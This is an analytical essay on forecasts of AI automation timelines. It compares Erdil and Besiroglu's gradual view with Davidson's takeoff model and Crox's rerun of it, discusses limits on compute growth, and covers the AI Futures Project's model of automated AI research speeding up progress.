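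Erdil also suggests estimating how much evolution has improved a skill by comparing the best people with the average person who has had as much practice. Evolution tends to narrow the differences between people in traits it has heavily optimized. No one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as everyone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of extra compute and software progress to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. Erdil takes this gap as a sign that evolution never improved chess-playing much. He treats differences between people as one clue among several.

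The paradox gives a good reason to expect plumbing to be automated long after programming. It less clearly supports a date of 2045 for remote work, which needs little dexterity. To defend that date, Erdil and Besiroglu have to argue that ordinary competence at desk work also depends on old, highly evolved skills. Their main example, from early 2025, was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could explain how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but when playing, it got stuck there for two or three days.

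Patel objected that long-term planning separates people from other animals, and that if it evolved as recently as language, Moravec's paradox implies that AI should learn it quickly. Erdil answered that animals also pursue long-term goals and already have many of the skills a good worker needs. He argued that people pulled ahead because language and imitation gave each generation much better training data.

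Both accounts of evolution are plausible, and Erdil's test, which looks at how much people differ in a skill, gives mixed results. Nearly everyone can adjust when a meeting moves or a form has an unfamiliar button, which suggests that this skill is heavily evolved. But people differ enormously in how well they run a large, year-long project, and Erdil says the same of senior managers. By his test, the longest and most ambitious planning should be among the easier kinds to automate, at least where enough data exists.

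Later results support Erdil's predicted order of automation more than they support a slow pace. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described very fast progress on large software projects whose results are easy to check. The post predicts that by the end of the year AI will complete half of such tasks that would take a skilled person years, provided they need few new ideas. Software engineering was on Erdil's early list, but he and Besiroglu had also said that AI lacked the ability to do long tasks, and it was now gaining that ability in software.

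Progress on messier work is harder to judge. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion at Mechanize, Niederman, Yang and Erdil described a test in which models spend up to 24 hours writing software that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models could compare their work with a perfect copy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes pressed a button to get past the start menu, but no model played the games to look for faults. The models' programs usually started well but went wrong once someone played. Developers have since released stronger models, so this is evidence about AI's weaknesses in the first half of 2026.

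Erdil's explanation of the result applies to more than games. The obvious faults in a complicated program are easy to fix, but many others appear only once in a million frames, and developers find them slowly through use. Even a single task can have a long tail of difficulty, so AI might do the first 90% of it years before it could do the rest without supervision.

The same thing can happen to a job. The 2025 essay on software engineering predicts that AI will soon write most code, while people keep planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. Fully replacing an engineer would take an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Software engineering could therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it automates fully. Erdil told Patel that tasks are also hard to separate, and that while booking a flight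 may be easy, few people have a job that consists of booking flights. In the threshold model, combining tasks counts as another task, perhaps one of the hardest.

How much this matters is still in dispute. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Besiroglu said in 2025 that he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a new game without having seen a guide to it, or if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion. He thought revenue of $100 billion was fairly likely and not very informative.

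Erdil's comparison with the brain can even support an early date. By his March 2025 estimate, developers already had enough compute to train and run something like a brain, and enough data for most tasks. They lacked only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumed that finding one would take more than the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP already spent on AI and at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He treated each order of magnitude in between as equally likely. Cumulative compute would grow by about three of those 15 orders of magnitude by 2030, which gave a 20% chance of success. He halved this to allow for errors in the method, leaving at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

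This calculation has a single unknown threshold, like the first imaginary forecaster's, so it gives no reason to expect gradual automation. Only the argument about evolution assigns different thresholds to different tasks.

### The cost of running the last tasks

Erdil expects a shortage of inference compute to delay the last tasks, because AI's advantage in speed and cost has been shrinking with each new kind of task. He roughly estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research does. Models that reason or act over many steps generate a lot of text before each answer or action, which takes time and compute. If the pattern continues, AI will at first do the hardest remote tasks no faster or more cheaply than people.

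Three examples are weak evidence of a trend, but the idea is consistent with *GATE*, in which running costs rise with difficulty. It also implies that AI can be slow at some tasks when it first becomes able to do them, although people who see a chatbot write a page in seconds often expect the same speed on everything else.

Erdil uses the idea to estimate a rough date by comparing data centres with brains. He assumes that AI will initially need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces.

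| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing power of one brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| All human brains | about 10²⁵ FLOP per second |
| Computation a dollar buys in 20 years, on current price trends | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Yearly spending on data centre compute | $10 trillion |
| Computation bought each year | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Data centre computing power | about 10²⁶ FLOP per second |

Data centres would then have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips combined provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, the equivalent of four million brains. Erdil considers $10 trillion a year a generous assumption, and he doesn't know whether AI software will be more or less efficient than a brain. He takes the result as a sensible default for when AI's work becomes more economically important than human work.

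The growth rate in this estimate is low. Going from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years means that computing power grows by about two-thirds (0.22 OOMs) a year. Even at that rate, data centres would match all human brains after about 15 years, not 20. If their computing power doubled every year, it would take 11. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of ten, which Erdil's range allows, the date moves by four or five years in either direction.

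Replacing remote workers should also take much less compute than matching every brain on Earth. Suppose a fifth of *GATE*'s labour force of 3.6 billion people do remote work for 40 hours a week. At any moment about 170 million of them are working, and their brains perform 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP per second, about 43 times what Nvidia's chips could do at the end of 2024. At Erdil's slow growth rate, data centres would reach that level in seven or eight years. If AI needed 100 times as much compute as a brain to do the same work, it would take about nine years longer. The compute needed to run AI could therefore delay full automation of remote work until around 2040, but only if AI is far less efficient than a brain. Otherwise, a delay that long would have to come from the abilities AI still lacks.

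Erdil also points out that in 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip, roughly the world's economic output per person. By his account, revenue per chip had barely changed since ChatGPT launched, although the models had improved enormously. He takes this as evidence that AI does not yet produce far more than a typical worker does with the same amount of computation.

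However, revenue is a poor measure of how much work a chip does. Competition pushes the price of AI towards the cost of the compute, and the customer keeps the rest of the benefit. If AI did a day's legal work for two dollars, it would add only two dollars to the industry's revenue. Flat revenue per chip could mean that AI does little more work per chip than before, or that competing companies have passed the improvement on to their customers through lower prices.

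Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that Erdil's view leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than people. He imagines a civilisation whose cleverest person is only as clever as today's median person, and where everyone thinks 50 times more slowly, and he expects its technology would advance much more slowly than ours. If so, AI that exceeded the best human researchers by a similar margin should speed up many fields, even if some still had to wait for experiments or materials.

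One possible defence is that the comparison with brains already accounts for speed and skill, since a faster or cleverer AI would do more work per FLOP. Erdil expects AI to be roughly as good as people, or worse, when it can first do all remote work, but thinks it could become much more productive later. The dispute would then be about how good AI is when it can first do all remote work.

Greenblatt answers that an average over all remote work hides the most important uses. Developers can already pay more to run a model faster, and they could use scarce compute in the few fields where speed is most valuable, long before there was enough for everyone's job. AI might then be far better than people at research while a person still had to handle a company's unusual invoices. Erdil doubts that AI research could speed itself up much without far more compute and data. If he is wrong, the compute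 needed to replace every remote worker would be a poor guide to when the last tasks are automated, because AI systems doing research could lower that requirement or find ways to meet it sooner.

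## The case that the whole range is crossed in a few years

The transition can be fast even if tasks have different compute thresholds. Tom Davidson's 2023 model spreads cognitive tasks over several orders of magnitude of compute, yet its median time from AI that can readily automate 20% of them to AI that can automate all of them is three years. Davidson derives this from estimates of the compute gap between those two levels and of how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows while AI crosses it. Later measurements have changed the growth estimate a great deal, but the size of the gap is still mostly guesswork.

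Davidson and Erdil disagree partly because they start counting at different points. Erdil's two decades begin with the first remote tasks, whereas Davidson's three years begin when AI can already take over 20% of cognitive work. Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, while AI that could do half of the work might already be transforming the economy.

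### Estimating the gap

Davidson based his estimate of four OOMs, with a plausible range of one to eight, on several kinds of evidence. He weights each kind from one to five in the full *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| What AI could not yet do in 2022 | Lowers the upper limit to about 9 OOMs | 3 |
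| Differences in training compute between fields | More than 3 OOMs, probably 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Gains from more training compute within a field | More than 4 OOMs, probably 5 | 3 |
| Time before a model gets useful feedback | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and ability in animals | Probably 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | Probably 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

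The largest training run of 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10³⁶, so the gap cannot exceed 11.5 OOMs. He also thought that a model trained on 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times as much as the 2022 run, still could not readily do a fifth of cognitive work, which lowers the maximum gap to nine OOMs.

The machine learning evidence suggests a fairly wide gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how much training compute the GPT language models would need to score 90% on various benchmarks, and found that the hardest would need four or five orders of magnitude more than the easiest. Davidson lowered this to three, partly because newer training methods get more from each order of magnitude. He then added two, because researchers choose benchmarks that are moderately hard for current AI, while real jobs vary much more in difficulty. Both adjustments are guesses,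 and they nearly cancel out.

Tasks can also have different compute thresholds because they need different training methods. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size. If AI can learn some jobs from text but has to learn others by trial and error, that difference alone could put their thresholds four OOMs apart.

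Davidson also looked at how quickly AI improves within one field. GPT-3 used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. He guessed that two more steps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language work to doing all of it, a total of five OOMs, or four with more efficient training. In the board game Go, one to three OOMs of training compute cover the range from an intermediate amateur to the world champion. Erdil put a similar range in chess at five OOMs. Davidson treats the Go result as a low-end estimate because a single game is weak evidence of how much jobs differ.

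The next piece of evidence uses Cotra's horizon length, which is how much a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. If a fifth of the work has a horizon of ten seconds and the hardest work has a horizon of a month, training for the hardest work takes about five orders of magnitude more compute than training for that fifth. Davidson gives this evidence little weight because he isn't sure the concept is useful.

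Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap. Human brains have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for a better way of learning. If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude wide. A comparison with rats suggests four to six, assuming breeders could in principle produce rats able to do a fifth of our cognitive work. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

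Studies of people suggest that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A neural network ten times larger needs roughly 100 times as much training compute, so crossing that gap would take two OOMs. This extrapolates far beyond the actual differences in size between human brains. As Davidson points out, it also assumes that a machine's abilities rise together, yet a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head.

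The last argument is more about how workplaces are organised than about brains. Suppose the economy has 100 small tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and a firm can't reorganise a job around AI until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI could then learn to do most of the tasks with little effect, after which nearly all jobs would become automatable at about the same time.

The narrow estimates mostly come from making one brain or system better at everything, while the wide ones come from comparing different kinds of task. The wide estimates seem more relevant because the gap is about differences between tasks, so four OOMs may be too few. But the difficulty of automating part of a job suggests a narrower gap, and the evidence is too weak to rule out two OOMs or seven.

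### From eight years to three

Davidson's first calculation assumes that nobody uses AI to speed up research or production. Growth still rises once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he expects when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the computation a dollar buys doubles at the same rate at first. Software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. Together, these trends add about 0.4 OOMs a year to the largest training run as hardware research picks up.

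Developers can also give the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips, which adds another 0.3 OOMs a year until the share reaches a limit. The largest run's compute therefore grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 later. If the increase in share covers one of the gap's four OOMs, the other three take about eight years.

Davidson's computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds obstacles that the simple calculation leaves out. For example, chipmakers need time to put a new design into production, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress. With these obstacles, and still no help from AI, the crossing takes 12 years.

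When the model includes AI's contributions to research and economic growth, the time drops to five years. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, which increases output further, although the remaining human tasks limit the benefit. Davidson estimates that automating a share x of research tasks multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is between 1.25 and about 2 when AI can do 20% of the tasks, and between 4 and 64 when it can do 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the crossing. AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

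Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This rules out very wide gaps when the requirement for AGI is low, so the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median crossing time falls to about four years. The simulations also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median crossing time to three years.

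| Percentile | Simulated years from 20% to 100% | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | |
| 3rd | | 0.1 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |
| 99th | 28 | |

The simulated percentiles include only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes between 10% and 20% of runs. Runs with harder targets tend to cross the range more slowly, so leaving out those that don't finish by 2100 makes the transition look somewhat faster.

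Davidson's own estimates have the same median as the model's but a wider range. He assigns about ten percentage points more probability to a crossing of under a year, mainly because capabilities might jump instead of rising smoothly with compute. Otherwise he expects the crossing to take about 30% longer than in the model, because the model leaves out the time needed to collect data, deploy AI and move people into new roles. His 90th percentile is 20 years, so he considers a transition as slow as Erdil's unlikely but possible.

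### Why an easier target means a faster crossing

The compute needed for AGI affects the speed of the transition in Davidson's model more than any other input, including the gap. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ effective FLOP, the 20% threshold must lie within the 5.5 OOMs between the largest training run of 2022 and that level, and Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to two or three OOMs. If AGI needs 10³⁸ or more, his best guess rises to five or six.

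When the target is easier, more of the world's AI chips are also still available for larger training runs. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest run could grow by three or four OOMs just by using a bigger share of these chips, but that this room would shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030. If AI reaches the 20% mark early, a developer can cover much of a small gap by renting existing chips, and a gap of two OOMs would take only two or three years, even without help from AI. If AI reaches 20% much later, the largest runs may already be using all the chips they can get, and further growth would have to wait for new factories, better chips and better software.

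When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ effective FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower, the median crossing time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. Forecasts of earlier automation therefore also tend to predict a faster transition.

Davidson argues that a transition lasting decades is therefore plausible only if AGI is extremely hard to build. AI that does a fifth of cognitive work could earn trillions of dollars a year, which would attract investment and speed up research. Training runs would then grow fast enough to reach any moderately high compute requirement within about ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu largely accept the condition, since they think the missing abilities need about nine more orders of magnitude of physical compute. They disagree with Davidson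 mainly about how hard the last tasks are.

If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes full automation come sooner in the model, because the 20% threshold is lower and AI starts helping with research earlier.

### Growth was faster than the models assumed

Davidson knew effective compute had been growing faster than his model assumed. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the previous decade at about one OOM a year, with 0.6 from physical compute and 0.4 from better algorithms. He expected spending to grow more slowly once developers reached the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply. He also thought algorithms for AGI might improve more slowly than those for narrow tasks. These expectations were reasonable, but the slowdown had not come by 2026.

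In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer measurements, as Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The original interactive version assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Crox used Epoch AI's figures, which gave about 12-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. This change alone moved the model's predicted date for full automation from around 2040 to late 2034.

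Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then counted up from that point using Davidson's model, which has roughly six OOMs between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. With both changes, the model reached full automation in late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030.

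He calls the years from when society recognizes AI's potential until full automation "crunch time". In his central scenario, AI can do 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028.

The new growth rate is better supported than the new requirement. Epoch AI measured the growth rate, but the requirement depends on Crox's judgement that the 2024 systems could do 2.5% of research tasks and on the six-OOM spacing he took from Davidson. In his slowest scenario, those systems could do only 1% and full automation is eight OOMs away, which puts the requirement at 10³⁵. The rerun assumes a spread across tasks, so its early date isn't evidence that the spread is narrow.

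A lower training requirement also makes the compute needed to run AGIs matter more. Davidson assumed that one AGI would need about 10¹⁶ effective FLOP per second. If a training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP took four months, the same chips could then run about ten trillion AGIs. The same calculation with Crox's requirement gives about two billion, fewer than the 3.6 billion workers in *GATE*. That would still be plenty for AI research and probably for all remote work. Jason Li estimates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

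Alexander's retrospective finds the same error in Cotra's biological anchors report. By his comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured figure was 10.7-fold. These numbers differ slightly from Crox's headline figures but show the same pattern. Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from software efficiency, which they expected to grow about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's data implied about 200%.

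Cotra's estimate of software progress relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve results on a narrow benchmark more directly than they can progress towards AGI. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main input.

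If software improves faster for hard tasks than for easy ones, the physical compute needed for hard tasks will fall faster, and the thresholds will move closer together. Assuming a single rate of software progress for all tasks leaves out this effect. The effect would strengthen the case for a fast crossing, but only if the pattern on benchmarks also holds for real work.

Alexander treats the forecast dates as mistaken because most current forecasts give earlier ones. The growth rates were clearly too low, but nobody will know how wrong the dates were until AGI arrives. He also cites Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who criticised Cotra's model for giving inputs such as software progress a single value instead of a range. A range would have shown how much the result depended on a number Cotra was very unsure about.

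The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold (0.6 to 0.8 OOMs).

Estimates of software progress are less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three for language models:

| Source | Estimate | OOMs a year |
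|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months | 0.45 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Efficiency grows about threefold a year | 0.48 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | A guess of about fourfold a year | 0.60 |

The slower end of the range that *GATE* cites, a halving every 16 months, would be only 0.23 OOMs a year. Adding Epoch AI's central figures gives total growth of about 1.15 OOMs (14-fold) a year. The low and high estimates give a range of about 0.8 to 1.4 OOMs a year.

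At 1.15 OOMs a year, AI would cross Davidson's four-OOM gap in three and a half years without help from AI in research. His 2023 estimate was similar only because it included that help. An eight-OOM gap would take only seven years. The fast case now depends less on AI speeding up its own development and more on whether developers can maintain the present pace.

### How long developers can keep up the pace

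Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long, because it has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Developers have kept up this pace partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. Unless they add chips faster to compensate, growth in training compute would then fall from 0.7 OOMs a year to about 0.55. The drop could be larger, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training.

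Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Their growth would therefore have to slow towards the industry's some time between 2028 and 2030. This leaves room for two to three and a half OOMs of growth in training compute from 2025 at the present pace, slightly less than the three or four Besiroglu expected.

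A single training run might keep growing for longer than a company's total compute, because developers use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and could move some of those chips to the run. The largest run whose size Epoch AI knows, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, which at full speed could do about 1,000 times that much computation in a year. In practice, a run could grow by well below three OOMs, because moving chips would reduce revenue and slow other research, and no data centre runs at full speed all year.

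Construction also limits how fast training compute can grow. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the power used by a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the largest site will grow only a little more than twofold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have to spread runs over several sites or use the chips more efficiently.

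Crox's 2025 rerun included rough limits for a single training run. He expected electricity to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP of physical compute, data at about 10³⁰, and delays in moving information between chips at about 10³¹. At 0.7 OOMs a year, a developer starting from Grok 4 in 2025 would reach the first level around the end of 2028 and the last around 2031. Crox thought most of the limits would take effect after 2030.

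Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have used up the spare chips, spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

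Growth would still be considerable after a slowdown. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, and performance per dollar is growing by 49% a year. The table below uses these figures and software progress of 0.45 OOMs a year, halved in the last row.

| What happens to training compute | Growth in effective compute (OOMs a year) | Time to cross 4 OOMs | Time to cross 8 OOMs |
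|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing fivefold a year | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| It grows only as fast as chip sales | 0.85 | 5 years | 9 years |
| It grows only as fast as chips improve | 0.62 | 6 years | 13 years |
| It grows only as fast as chips improve, and software progress halves | 0.40 | 10 years | 20 years |

Industrial limits can therefore stretch the crossing from three or four years to about ten, but not to several decades unless the gap is also wide. Software matters more as chip growth slows. In the third row it provides almost three-quarters of the growth, though Erdil doubts that software would keep improving as fast without more chips.

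The date of the slowdown depends partly on how quickly automation advances. Davidson estimates that AI could add $10 trillion a year at the 20% mark, which is ten times what the industry will spend on compute in 2026. If AI reaches that mark before 2028 or so, investors will have a strong reason to keep funding growth, although much of the benefit may go to customers. If AI is still far from 20% when spending reaches its limits, developers will have to start crossing the range with slower growth and most of the spare chips already in use.

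## The case that automated AI research overtakes the spread

If AI research is one of the easier jobs to automate, AI could cross even a wide spread of thresholds quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, hold this view. They expect AI to take over coding first and then the rest of AI research, while much other work is still beyond it. AI systems would then improve AI faster than people can, so although the hardest tasks would still have high thresholds, AI would reach those thresholds soon after the low ones.

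In what forecasters call a research feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The loop is "software-only" when it runs on better algorithms without more chips. Davidson's simulations include such a loop and allow for research being easier to automate than other work, but they also rely on AI raising investment and output. In the majority of the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI.

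### What early research automation does to a wide spread

Suppose tasks' compute thresholds are spread evenly across ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) and effective compute grows by one OOM a year. After three OOMs, AI can do all of AI research. From then on, growth stays the same, triples or rises tenfold, depending on the scenario. The last column shows what happens if AI can't do all of AI research until after eight OOMs.

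| Growth once AI does the research | Time to cross the last 7 OOMs | Whole crossing | Whole crossing if research comes at OOM 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 times as fast | 2.3 years | 5.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 10 times as fast | 0.7 years | 3.7 years | 8.2 years |

In the tenfold case, the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year for three years, then goes from 30% to 100% in a little over eight months. Anyone watching the first three years would see only gradual automation. The speed-up also makes the width of the spread matter much less, since another seven OOMs of hard tasks would add only eight months instead of seven years. How early AI research is automated matters far more, because a tenfold speed-up that comes at the eighth OOM saves less than two years.

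The example is simplified, since AI would speed up research before it could do all of it. The example also multiplies all growth in effective compute, whereas a software-only loop would speed up only the software part. At recent rates, training compute adds about 0.7 OOMs a year and software adds about 0.45. If software improved ten times as fast, total growth would increase about four and a half times, from 1.15 to 5.2 OOMs a year. For total growth to increase tenfold, software would need to improve 24 times as fast.

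Software progress may also hit a ceiling, though nobody knows where it is. If *GATE*'s default ceiling of four more OOMs of software progress is right, at least three of the seven remaining OOMs would have to come from more computation. At 0.7 OOMs a year, that would take more than four years, compared with about six years for all seven OOMs with no speed-up. A software-only loop could therefore cross a narrow spread but stall partway through a wide one.

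### How the AI Futures model works

Davidson and *GATE* base the compute requirement for AGI on comparisons with the brain, and they split AI research into many tasks that AI takes over as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 uses benchmark results instead of brain comparisons. METR, a nonprofit, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons and guess how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's coders.

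The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's contribution to research. It also lets time horizons grow faster than exponentially, on the reasoning that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Assuming ordinary exponential growth instead moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034, so the forecast depends heavily on a theoretical assumption about the curve's shape.

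The model divides research into coding, which lets a company run experiments sooner, and "research taste", which is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once AI can do all the coding, further improvement in coding helps less and less because the company has limited compute for experiments, but better taste keeps helping because the company learns more from each experiment. The model tracks AI's progress through five milestones.

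| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding, in place of its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI software research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
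| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model estimates the last two milestones by converting research ability into general ability, a step its authors call very rough. It does not list the economy's tasks or give separate thresholds for work such as bookkeeping and law, so it provides little evidence about how far the thresholds for the hardest cognitive tasks lie above the one for AI research. It also leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland adjusted for these by hand, raising his probability that superintelligence comes within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%.

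The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an August revision of the model. One setting controls the spread within coding, that is, whether AI masters coding tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of hard ones. The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is above 100%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some coding for people, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

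### When the loop speeds itself up

After AI has taken over research, the pace depends on whether each doubling of its contribution takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes b times as long as the last. The time for n doublings is

d × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before, then for b below one the total time never exceeds d ÷ (1 − b) months, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of six months and a b of 0.7, that limit is 20 months. If b equals one, every doubling takes six months.

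| Length of each doubling relative to the last (b) | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 13 years |

The group's earlier model, from April 2025, used a central value of 0.7 for b. The December model estimates b for improvements in taste alone, with no extra compute or coding. It combines the difference between top and median researchers, the rate at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Lifland's median was 1.2, which means each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations b was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7.

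The group's central estimate in December 2025 was therefore that better taste alone would not set off a runaway loop. Growth in compute makes progress in the full model faster than the table suggests. The August revision slows that progress by including the time a developer needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm. A small change in b can lengthen the timeline from two years to more than a decade, and there are no data on AI with better taste than the best human researchers.

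### From *AI 2027* to the August forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the same mechanism as a detailed scenario. Lifland describes its main steps in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and reaches superintelligence about a year later. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

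The earlier forecasting model overstated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's median settings, the December model gives a date of December 2031 for a superhuman coder, five years later than its predecessor. About two of those years come from reducing the effect of early research automation, because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the help from weaker systems. Another year comes from including the compute that experiments need.

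*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown quickly, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario takes 1.75 years to get from spring 2025 to automated coding. At 75% of that pace it would take 2.3 years, so automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

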